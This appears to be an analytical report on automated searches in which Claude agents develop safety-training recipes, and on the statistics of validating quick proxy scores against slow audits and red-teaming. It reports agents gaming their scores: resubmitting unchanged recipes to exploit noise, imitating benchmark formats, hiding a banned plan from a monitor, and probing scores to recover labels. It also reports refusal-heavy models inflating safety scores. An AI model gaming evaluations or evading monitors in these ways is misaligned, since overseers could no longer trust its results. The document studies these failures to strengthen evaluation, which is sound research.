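The best sycophancy recipe closed 67.7 per cent of the headroom on a test of feedback on users' work and 33.3 per cent on a test built from posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. Its overall score was 26.4 per cent, which implies that it closed only about 8.2 per cent on the remaining test, of factual answers:

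$$(0.677 \times 0.333 \times 0.082)^{1/3} \approx 0.264$$

An ordinary average of the three would be 36 per cent. If the recipe had made no progress on factual answers, the ordinary average would still be about 34 per cent, but the geometric mean would be zero. So agents could not win by excelling on one benchmark and neglecting another.

Each benchmark had to finish within about 30 minutes, and if the full version took too long, Chen and colleagues used a smaller sample or a faster judge. They also read roughly 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark to check that its labels were correct and that it brought out the intended behaviour. They did this once, before the search began, and no person had to grade individual recipes. A team of five agents that scores 150 recipes in 48 hours spends about 1.6 agent-hours on each.

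The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples each, so the scores were noisy. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged recipe in the hope that noise would raise its score. One such resubmission reached the top three in its search. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format or hid a banned plan from the monitor. None of these recipes became a reported winner.

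### What the agents gained from frequent scores

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 recipe ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. For all seven failures that people worked on, the agents found a recipe that scored higher than the best human idea. This took an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85 per cent of the headroom on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The first figure averages the best recipes from several searches, while the second averages all six human proposals. The agents' best recipe in the main deception search was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

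The 28 researchers also never saw a score, so they could not revise their ideas, while the agents could learn from about 150 results. For this reason, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison of ability. It is better evidence of how much frequent feedback helps, because an expert who had to wait four weeks for each result would be in much the same position as these researchers.

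### The hidden benchmark

For each failure, Chen and colleagues withheld an additional benchmark from the agents, which had to test the same kind of misbehaviour with different material. The agents working on deception optimised for three parts of MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The hidden benchmark was DeceptionBench, which gives the model other incentives to deceive. For prompt injection, the hidden benchmark tested the model as an agent using tools instead of on text exercises. The change was smaller for power seeking and privacy, where the hidden questions came from new parts of a benchmark the agents had already optimised for.

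For all ten failures, the recipe with the highest quick score beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. If training had been equally likely to help or hurt, this would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. The quick scores therefore correctly indicated improvement over the original model. But a search also needs them to rank recipes correctly, and comparing the winner with the original model doesn't test that.

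### Audit scores from the bottom of the ranking to the top

The final test was a Petri audit, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge. The judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Models trained with the recipes that Chen and colleagues had chosen using the hidden benchmark did better than the original models on almost every type of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. Chen and colleagues also found the improvement when they applied the recipes to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

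For deception and prompt injection, they also audited recipes that had lost. They ranked every recipe that passed the capability check and had a quick score above zero, then ran 100 audits on each of four recipes from different parts of the ranking.

| Position in the quick-score ranking | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no recipe | 7.5 | 8.7 |
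| Bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle (54th percentile for deception) | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner (99th percentile for deception) | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The quick score was good at separating poor recipes from decent ones but much less useful for choosing among the decent ones. On prompt injection, the middle recipe produced a 6.2-point improvement, compared with 6.6 points for the winner. On deception, the winner did no better than the middle recipe. The bottom deception recipe was significantly worse than no training, even though its quick score was positive.

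The two leading deception scores each have a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the winner could be anywhere from about 0.7 points safer than the middle recipe to 1.1 points less safe. Reliably detecting a half-point difference would take about 650 audits of each recipe.

Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the flattening:

- The benchmarks may have nothing more to teach. Once a recipe does fairly well on them, a higher score may reflect skill at those particular tests. More varied benchmarks would then produce safer models.
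- The models may be near their limit. A small model with 30 minutes of training may be unable to become much safer without losing other abilities. Larger models or longer training would then help, and better benchmarks would not.
- The gain may not be flattening at all. The audit score may improve by the same amount each time the quick score doubles. A recipe would then gain as much from moving from 5 to 10 per cent as from 40 to 80 per cent, and most of the improvement would come early.

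Four recipes per failure are too few to tell the three explanations apart, because all three predict a large gain at the bottom of the ranking and a small one at the top. With only one recipe at each position, researchers could also mistake a quirk of that recipe for an effect of its score. They would need to audit many more recipes in the upper half to tell a flat line from a slow rise. To find out whether the benchmarks or the models set the limit, they would have to run new searches with other benchmarks and larger models.

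The answer affects how long a search should run. Across the ten searches, the best quick score reached about 80 per cent of its final value in the first quarter of the run. If the benchmarks provide no further information about safety beyond the middle of the ranking, much of the remaining time may have raised the quick score without making the model safer.

Two other searches suggest that the quick score can be a poor guide to which of the top-scoring recipes is safer. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy and power-seeking searches, but let agents train only recipes that a judge model rated as surprising. On sycophancy, the best surprising recipe closed 34 per cent of the headroom, compared with 26 per cent for the ordinary search's best recipe, but it did worse in the audit and was barely better than the original model. On power seeking, the two recipes tied at 41 per cent, but the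 surprising one was far safer in the audit. A developer relying on quick scores would have picked the worse sycophancy recipe and had no reason to prefer the better power-seeking one, though these are single runs.

### Searches that optimise a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents needed several benchmarks by giving some teams only one. A team working on prompt injection closed 70.9 per cent of the headroom on its benchmark. On two other benchmarks that test the same failure, its winning recipe closed 2.0 per cent and minus 11.9 per cent, the negative figure meaning that the model did worse than before.

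The same recipe closed 69.4 per cent on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark for prompt injection. A developer who had tested it only there would have concluded that it worked well in general. Testing on one hidden benchmark can therefore fail to show that a recipe is narrow if that benchmark resembles the one the agents optimised for.

In the larger jailbreak version of this experiment, three teams of eight agents trained and scored 453 recipes in total, with each team optimising for a different benchmark.

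| Benchmark the team optimised | Headroom closed on it by a typical agent's best recipe |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

Almost none of this improvement carried over. Chen and colleagues tested each team's winner on three other measures, one of which was the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams. In each case one measure rose and two fell.

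These searches also show how easily refusals can raise a safety score. To pass an over-refusal check, each recipe's model had to answer at least 58 per cent of a set of harmless prompts. On HarmBench, recipes that failed the check closed 80.1 per cent of the headroom, compared with 28.6 per cent for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2 and 43.1 per cent. One rejected model answered only 6 per cent of the harmless prompts. Without the check, the agents would have had a strong incentive to produce models like that one.

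### Using the audit as the search score

An audit can also guide the search directly. Chen and colleagues tried this on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Twelve agents, each with eight GPUs, worked on each model for a week and tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. Petri ran 548 adversarial conversations with every checkpoint (a saved version of a model).

Petri was used because it was fast. Ordinary benchmarks would have required 30 to 50 tests per checkpoint to cover ten failures, whereas one set of Petri conversations could supply scores for all ten. A person spending two minutes on each conversation would need 18 hours to read those for one checkpoint, and about 6,200 hours for the 340 checkpoints that the agents scored on the smaller model.

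The ordinary geometric mean was too strict for this task. The original models were already fairly safe on most of the ten dimensions, and a single one without improvement would have reduced the whole score to zero. Chen and colleagues therefore took the geometric mean over only the dimensions that improved, then multiplied it by the share that improved. If $k$ of the ten improved, the score is

$$\frac{k}{10}\left(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k\right)^{1/k}$$

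A recipe that closes 40 per cent of the headroom on five of the ten dimensions and none on the other five scores 20 per cent, the same as a recipe that closes 20 per cent on all ten.

| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints scored in a week | 340 | 227 |
| Checkpoints that passed every check | 267 | 137 |
| Average audit score, original model | 6.20 | 6.54 |
| Average audit score, best accepted checkpoint | 4.92 | 4.30 |
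| Headroom closed by the best accepted checkpoint | 21.6% | 38.7% |
| Headroom closed by the highest-scoring rejected checkpoint | 48.0% | 54.4% |
| Rejections that involved over-refusal | 69 of 73 | 84 of 90 |

At these rates, each agent completed a cycle in about six hours on the smaller model and nine on the larger. The agents' GPUs would cost about $40,000 per week-long search at the $2.50 per GPU-hour used earlier, or roughly $120 to $180 per scored checkpoint, excluding audits. That is far more than it costs to run benchmarks on a small model, but still cheap and fast enough for hundreds of rounds of feedback.

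Both searches slowed down well before the week ended. On the larger model, the agents found the winning submission with 80 hours left, and none of their next 112 submissions beat it. On the smaller model, they passed half of the final score within two hours.

The over-refusal check again rejected the highest-scoring checkpoints. On the smaller model, the top rejected checkpoint beat the accepted winner on nine of the ten dimensions. On self-harm, for example, it closed 57.8 per cent of the headroom, compared with 13.3 per cent for the winner. But it also refused reasonable requests much more often. The agents could therefore get a better safety score, but had not found a way to do so without making the model less helpful.

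Even the accepted winners barely passed the over-refusal check, which rejected a checkpoint only if the whole 95 per cent interval around its over-refusal score lay above a limit. On GLM-4-32B the limit was 1.024, and the winner's interval ran from 1.024 to 1.071. On Qwen2.5-72B the winner passed by 0.001. An agent that tries hundreds of recipes will tend to find ones that produce models that refuse as much as the check permits, so a developer has to set the limit at a level of refusal they would accept.

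Other checks rejected models that produced gibberish, which a judge can mistake for harmlessness. They also rejected models that remarked more often that they were being tested. Counting such remarks is a weak safeguard for stronger models, which can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Mythos Preview did.

Once agents optimise for the audit's score, the audit can no longer independently test the result. Chen and colleagues don't report testing the winning recipes on a hidden benchmark or with a different kind of audit. Those recipes may make the models safer in general, or they may work mainly against Petri's way of writing scenarios and judging answers. The single-benchmark searches are a good reason to check which is the case.

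### A search on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a model close to release. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. To keep each cycle short, they let Sonnet 5 change only the training data.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the headroom in a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the winning recipe used data roughly 15,000 times more efficiently than its production alignment procedure.

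This is good evidence that an automated search can quickly improve an audit score. It is weaker evidence that 60 hours of searching can replace Anthropic's full alignment training, because Sonnet 5 chose its recipe using the same audit that measured the result. Anthropic's training also has to address behaviours outside the ten failures, such as political bias. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last after extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

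If the Opus search used 548 conversations per checkpoint, as the searches on the open models did, the audit was also too small to detect failures as rare as the worst ones in Mythos Preview.

### The weak-to-strong study and a failed transfer

An earlier Anthropic study shows what can happen when researchers move a high-scoring recipe to a production model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to train a strong model using only labels from a much weaker model. Researchers study this setup as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

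The score was the share of the performance gap recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

That score came from a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the same method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding when the researchers applied it to those new subjects. The agents' second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at coding.

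Wen and colleagues then took one of the agents' top methods, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within noise. A high score on small models therefore doesn't guarantee a measurable benefit on a large one. This is not strong evidence that such transfers fail in general, because they tried only one method and suspect that their simple way of extracting the model's preferences was at fault. Chen and colleagues' recipes transferred better, though mostly between small models.

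The agents in the April study also exploited the scoring system in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Capping submissions stopped this only when the cap was around ten over hundreds of hours of work, which would leave a search with almost no feedback. Some shortcuts also worked on the tests meant to catch them, because the unfamiliar maths and coding problems contained the same exploitable patterns as the familiar ones.

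Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from inventing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. Both studies support this for problems that researchers can score automatically. In each, agents produced high-scoring recipes within days, but it was harder to tell how much the scores meant.

### Missing human checks

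Chen and colleagues report no human red-teaming of any winning model. They relate quick benchmarks to a hidden benchmark and an automated audit, but nobody has checked whether expert red-teamers would agree with the audit about which recipe is safest.

Claude models also did most of the work at every stage, from proposing the recipes and approving the code to conducting the audits and judging the answers. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with similar training may make similar mistakes, so the auditor may miss the same weaknesses as the agent that proposed the recipe. They also argue that optimisation concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them, because the mistakes they do notice get removed.

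Chen and colleagues respond that their problem is safer to automate than most alignment research because they use a benchmark, not fallible human judgment, to determine whether a recipe works. This is convincing when a program can check the result against a fixed rule. It is less convincing for benchmarks that use a judge model, and it does not address harms that the benchmarks leave out.

It is also difficult for people to review the search itself. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated research projects at Arcadia Impact, an organisation outside Anthropic. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often formed mistaken impressions. The agents sometimes cheated openly when told to raise a score, and at other times followed the metric but misunderstood what the researchers wanted to learn. Red-teaming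 the final model would be simpler in one respect, because testers could look for harmful behaviour without first understanding how the agents produced the recipe.

### Failures too slow for this kind of search

Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of recipes because every failure they studied appears in a short test. They warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, but this warning is about failures that take days of agentic work to appear.

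In their own results, the agents in a typical search reached about 80 per cent of their final score after a quarter of the run, or roughly 38 of 150 recipes. Five agents can try that many in 12 hours. If scoring each recipe took one day-long task, they would need about eight days, and much longer if the failure were too rare to show up in a single task.

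## How closely a proxy must track the slow judgment

A search like Chen and colleagues' ends with about 150 scored recipes, and the developer has to pick only one or a few for slower tests. How much this choice improves safety depends on how well the quick score agrees with the reference judgment.

### The gain from choosing the best of 150

Give each recipe two numbers. $X$ is its proxy score and $Y$ is the result it would get from the slow test. Both are in standard deviations from the average recipe, with higher numbers meaning safer. Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ have a bivariate normal distribution, so that each follows a bell curve and they have a linear relationship with correlation $\rho$. Then

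$$Y = \rho X + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal draw unrelated to $X$. It stands for everything about a recipe's safety that the proxy does not pick up.

The developer chooses the recipe with the highest $X$. That choice has nothing to do with $\varepsilon$, which therefore averages zero among chosen recipes. If $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, the expected safety of the chosen recipe is

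$$E[Y_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\, m_N$$

For 150 recipes, $m_N$ is about 2.65, so a perfect proxy would gain the developer 2.65 standard deviations, and a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 would gain half of that. The table converts these gains into rates of harmful answers. It assumes that the average recipe produces a model that gives harmful answers to 30 per cent of attacks, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between recipes.

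| Correlation | Gain (standard deviations) | Harm rate of the chosen recipe | Chance of ranking two random recipes correctly | Recipes to slow-test for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 17% | 100% | 150 |
| 0.86 | 2.3 | 19% | 83% | about 54 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 23% | 67% | 6 or 7 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 27% | 56% | about 2 |

These correlations are illustrative, and none was measured across recipes. The 0.86 is the best judge's correlation in Gupta and colleagues' check of Bloom, which compared scores on single transcripts.

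A developer who gave every recipe a four-week test could compare 13 in a year, for a gain of about 1.7 standard deviations. Using a proxy to choose from 150 recipes in 48 hours does better if the proxy's correlation with the slow test is above about 0.63. Even a correlation of 0.2 gains half a standard deviation in those two days. Slow-testing a single recipe for a month gains nothing on average, because there is no other result to compare it with.

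Trying more recipes does little to make up for a poor proxy. Trying 1,500 recipes instead of 150 would raise the expected maximum from 2.65 to about 3.35. At a correlation of 0.5, the gain would rise from 1.3 to 1.7, but a developer could get the same improvement with 150 recipes by raising the correlation to 0.63. Optimising a proxy can also change how closely it tracks the target. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, attacks benefited from judges' false alarms.

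### Correlation among the finalists

A proxy that ranks all 150 recipes well may rank the best 15 poorly. The best recipes have similar proxy scores, so $X$ varies less among them, while the part of safety that the proxy misses varies as much as before. If $s^2$ is the variance of the proxy scores within the selected group, the correlation within that group is

$$\rho_{\text{group}} = \frac{\rho s}{\sqrt{\rho^2 s^2 + 1-\rho^2}}$$

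For a bell curve, $s^2$ is about 0.36 in the top half and 0.17 in the top tenth.

| Correlation over all recipes | Within the top half by proxy score | Within the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

A developer who checks a proxy on recipes of every quality, including terrible ones, will therefore get a number that makes the proxy look better than it is. In Chen and colleagues' audits, the winning deception recipe did no better than a middling one, which fits this pattern, but the audits cover too few recipes to confirm it.

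Pooling easy and hard test items can also make a proxy look better than it is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with reference labels. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from some prompts getting better responses than others. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved 21 per cent of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have produced.

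In the bivariate normal model, that percentage equals the correlation, so a correlation of 0.27 should have given 27 per cent. Ties probably explain part of the shortfall, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in two-thirds of pairs. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge which response was better, instead of asking it to score each one separately, raised the figure from 21 to 61 per cent.

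Landesberg studied the choice between responses and notes that an overall correlation can still be suitable for comparing whole models. But a recipe search could have the same problem. If a developer validates a proxy on models from several families, the proxy may score well because it distinguishes the families, which doesn't help the developer choose between recipes for one starting model.

### How medicine tests a surrogate

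Drug developers also have to replace slow outcomes with quick ones. They use surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as blood pressure, that stand in for outcomes that matter to patients, such as death.

Surrogates can fail badly. In the CAST trial, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs meant to suppress extra heartbeats, hoping to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial enrolled 1,498 patients and ended early, after an average of 10 months, because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on a placebo.

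A surrogate can predict which patients will do well without predicting which treatments will help them. *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* notes that patients with milder symptoms may have better outcomes, yet a treatment that eases the symptoms may leave the outcome unchanged. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* therefore calls for evidence on both kinds of prediction.

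*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes how researchers compare treatments' effects on a surrogate with their effects on the final outcome across many trials. They plot each trial as one point, with the effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and the effect on the final outcome on the vertical axis. They then fit a line through the points and report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the final effects that the line explains.

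Kidney disease is one of the best examples. Patients may take 10 to 20 years to reach kidney failure, so researchers measure how quickly the kidneys lose their ability to filter blood. Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025) report an $R^2$ of 0.97 across 66 trials, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.82 to 1, in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*.

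There is no international agreement on how high the correlation must be. Germany's health technology agency, IQWiG, accepts a surrogate if the whole confidence interval for the correlation lies above 0.85, and considers it unvalidated if the whole interval lies below 0.7, according to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*. For cases in between, it uses the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real effect on the outcome.

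A validated surrogate may work for only one kind of treatment. Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues give the example of LDL cholesterol, which predicts deaths from heart disease well for statins but seems to predict them less well for other cholesterol drugs, such as fibrates.

### A validation study for safety recipes

In a safety version of this test, each recipe takes the place of a trial. The effect on the surrogate is how much the recipe changes the starting model's quick score, and the effect on the outcome is how much it changes the result of expert red-teaming. Existing studies of judge models mostly compare verdicts on single responses, so they are closer to the evidence on individual patients.

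To run the study, a developer would apply perhaps 20 recipes to the same starting model and have experts attack each resulting model for the same number of hours. The experts would not know the recipes or their quick scores, and they would also record refusals of reasonable requests. About half the recipes should come from the top of the quick ranking, because the developer will have to choose among those, and the developer should report the correlation within that group separately. The study should also include several kinds of recipe because, as with the cholesterol drugs, a proxy that works for one kind, such as changes to the training data, might fail for another, such as changes to the loss.

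Twenty recipes would give only a rough estimate of the correlation. A measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95 per cent interval of about 0.07 to 0.77. A developer would need about 86 recipes to pass the German rule if the measured correlation were 0.9, or 15 if it were 0.95. Ofcom's example implies 100 person-days for each further model, so 20 recipes would take 2,000 person-days and 86 would take 8,600.

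A cheaper study could give each model 20 hours of expert attacks. For 20 recipes, that is 400 hours, or about $40,000 at the rate OpenAI reportedly paid for testing GPT-4. But shorter tests give noisier results. If two teams' results on the same models correlated at only 0.7, we would expect even a perfect proxy to correlate with one team's results at no more than about 0.84, so it would probably fail the German rule.

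Internet companies do this kind of validation with data they already have. They run many A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users, and log both the quick measurements and the later outcomes. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses such records to find the best weighted combination of quick measurements. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites a check at Netflix of 1,098 test arms from 200 A/B tests. Predictions from 14 days of data were consistent with the 63-day outcome 95 per cent of the time, and had a precision of 79 per cent for decisions to launch.

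A developer of safety recipes could keep a similar log of every model that gets both a quick score and a slow test. At a dozen slow tests a year, collecting 200 entries would take more than 16 years.

### Correcting a judge's average with a few human labels

A developer can use validation to decide whether to trust a proxy's ranking. If experts can label some of the responses, the developer can also correct the proxy's score for a particular model. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining many machine-learning predictions with a few trusted measurements.

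Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model gives harmful answers.

1. A judge model grades 10,000 answers and flags 12 per cent as harmful.
2. Experts label another 200 answers, chosen at random from the same test, and find that 18 (9 per cent) are harmful.
3. The judge grades those 200 as well and flags 26 (13 per cent). It catches 15 of the 18 harmful answers and raises 11 false alarms.
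4. On these answers the judge's figure is 4 points too high, so the developer subtracts 4 points from the 12 per cent and gets 8 per cent.

If $f$ is the judge's verdict, $Y$ the experts' label, $N$ the number of answers that only the judge grades (marked with a tilde) and $n$ the number that both grade, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big) = 0.12 - (0.13-0.09) = 0.08$$

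The 95 per cent margin of error depends on how much the judge's errors vary and how much its verdicts vary:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

The margin of error here, using both the experts' labels and the judge's verdicts, is about 3.7 points. The experts' 200 labels alone would give 9 per cent with a margin of 4.0 points, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduces the margin by only about 0.3 points.

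*PPI++* (2023) improves on this method by giving the judge less weight when it is less accurate. In this example the best weight is about 0.55. With that weight, the one-point difference between the judge's two averages (12 and 13 per cent) lowers the experts' figure from 9 to about 8.5 per cent. The margin falls to 3.0 points. Reaching that margin without the judge would have taken about 350 expert labels.

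The correction is valid even for a poor judge, though a poor judge saves little work. But *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the judge's predictions must be independent of the labelled data. A developer who rewrites the judge's instructions after studying its mistakes on the 200 answers therefore needs a new set of labels.

It is tempting to measure a judge's errors on one recipe and reuse the correction for the others. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction based on two error rates that makes this possible. Let $\hat p$ be the share of answers the judge flags, $q_1$ the share of harmful answers it catches and $q_0$ the share of harmless answers it passes. The corrected harm rate is

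$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. In the earlier example of a recipe that led a model to answer in stories, the judge flagged 42 per cent of the first model's answers and 39 per cent of the storytelling model's. The true rates were 30 and 50 per cent. Correcting both figures with the first model's error rates gives 30 and 26 per cent, so the more dangerous model still looks safer, and the false gap has grown from 3 points to 4.

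The growth comes from the denominator, known as Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, and dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured $J$ on two models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions. On biology, one judge had a $J$ of 0.09 for the first model and 0.38 for the second. In one comparison, sharing the correction led to a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for every model before sharing anything, which takes some of the labour that sharing was meant to save.

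Even a perfect correction covers only the grading, and not the attacks that a red team would have invented.

### The limit on saving labels

Dorner and colleagues worked out how many expert labels a judge can save at best. Let $r$ be the correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts on one model's answers, which is different from the correlation across recipes. With an unlimited supply of judge verdicts, each expert label becomes worth at most

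$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

labels. In the example with 200 labels, $r^2$ is about 0.43, and the limit is about 1.76.

Their main result is that this factor cannot exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. The result has exact conditions. The experts and the judge both give yes-or-no verdicts, the developer picks the answers to label uniformly at random, and the estimate is unbiased. If $b$ is the share of the model's answers that the experts consider good and $AG$ is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the experts agree, the last condition is

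$$0.5 \le AG \le b$$

Then $r^2$ is at most 0.5, and the judge can save at most half the labels, however many answers it grades.

In a safety test, $b$ is the share of answers that are safe, so the condition gets easier to meet as models get safer. If a model is safe 99 per cent of the time, a judge that agrees with experts on 98.8 per cent of answers falls under the limit. The earlier judge that caught four of ten failures had exactly this rate of agreement, and its $r^2$ of about 0.16 means it would save a developer only about 16 per cent of the labels. As a search produces safer models, its judge therefore saves less labour, unless the judge improves too.

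A more accurate judge can save more labelling. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the usual correction method can cut the number of labels needed to as little as a quarter. Dong and colleagues' judge, which checked answers from easily fooled search agents against a checklist, would probably have cut it to between a fifth and a third. The judge's task was much easier than the agents' task, which is one of the exceptions that Dorner and colleagues name.

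They also tested the limit on existing data. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, the factor stayed below 2 in nearly every case. The main exception was when a leading model judged a much weaker one. In earlier applications of these methods, using a judge rarely helped more than collecting 50 per cent more labels would have.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, report a much larger saving. They calibrated a judge's scores using expensive labels for 5 per cent of the data. When they compared five ways of producing answers, two at a time, they ranked the pairs correctly 99 per cent of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost. This does not contradict the limit, because ranking models can require far less precision than estimating each one's score, especially when the models differ a lot. They also used a small labelled sample from each model to check whether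 the shared calibration still held, and so detected a model designed to fool the judge. For recipes with similar results, the check would need many more labels.

Expert labelling of every recipe in a search is still impractical. A developer would need about 1,200 expert labels per recipe to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a harm rate of 9 per cent from one of 6 per cent. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how much a judge reduces the number of expert labels needed. A judge with an $r^2$ of 0.43 would reduce it to about 680. At two minutes per label, the labelling would take 23 hours for one recipe and about 3,400 hours for 150.

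### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide which recipes experts should review and how many answers they should label for each.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, answer the question about labels. Suppose the judge grades every answer at a cost of $c_g$ and experts label a random share $\pi$ of them at a cost of $c_h$ each. If $H$ is the experts' score and $G$ the judge's, the best share is

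$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{E[(H-G)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(H)-E[(H-G)^2]}}$$

For yes-or-no verdicts, $E[(H-G)^2]$ is the rate at which the judge and the experts disagree. Suppose an expert label costs 1,000 times as much as a judge's verdict and 9 per cent of answers are harmful. If the judge and the experts disagree on 7 per cent of answers, as in the worked example, experts should label about 8 per cent of the answers, and the developer saves only about 12 per cent of the cost of using experts alone. If the disagreement rate falls to 2 per cent, experts should label about 2 per cent of the answers, and the saving rises to about 73 per cent.

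If the judge disagrees with the experts too often, the best policy is to ignore it and have experts label everything. This applies to the judge that caught four of ten failures, because when 1 per cent of answers are harmful, its disagreement rate of 1.2 per cent exceeds the 0.99 per cent variance of the experts' labels. A weighted correction such as PPI++ could still get its 16 per cent saving. A developer can also send experts the answers the judge is least certain about, which helps most when some answers are much harder to grade than others.

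A developer can use multi-fidelity search to decide which recipes to test. The method comes from the study of bandit problems, in which a player tries several options, called arms, to find the best one. In *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification* (2024), the player can measure each arm cheaply and roughly or expensively and accurately. The aim is to find, at the lowest total cost, the arm that does best on the most accurate measurement. In a recipe search, each recipe is an arm, and the expert test is the most accurate measurement.

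These methods save money by using cheap tests to rule out candidates. *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited* (2023) assumes that the largest possible gap between each cheap measurement and the accurate one is known. Suppose a quick test's harm rate is always within 8 points of the rate found by a slow red-team test, and the best recipe so far has a red-team rate of 15 per cent. A recipe with a quick-test rate of 24 per cent must have a red-team rate of at least 16 per cent, so the developer can drop it without running the slow test. A recipe with a quick-test rate of 20 per cent might still be better than the best so far, and only the slow test can show whether it is.

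No developer has such a guarantee for a safety proxy. A validation study could estimate the usual gap, but the gap might be larger for a new kind of recipe. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) relaxes part of the assumption by allowing the proxy to improve as the search goes on.

Some expert tests are unavoidable. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that if a judge's bias differs between candidates, even unlimited judge scores cannot guarantee finding the best one. In a simulation built to show this, choosing by the judge alone never found the best candidate. The paper also reports that concentrating human checks where they were most useful cost about 10 per cent less than checking at a fixed rate, with the same accuracy.

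The bivariate normal model gives a rough idea of how many recipes to send to the experts. In the table, a developer ranks 150 recipes by proxy, gives the top few a slow test and keeps the best. The values show the expected safety of that final choice, in standard deviations above the average recipe, assuming that the slow test makes no errors.

| Correlation | Top recipe by proxy | Best of top 3 | Best of top 5 | Best of top 15 |
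|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
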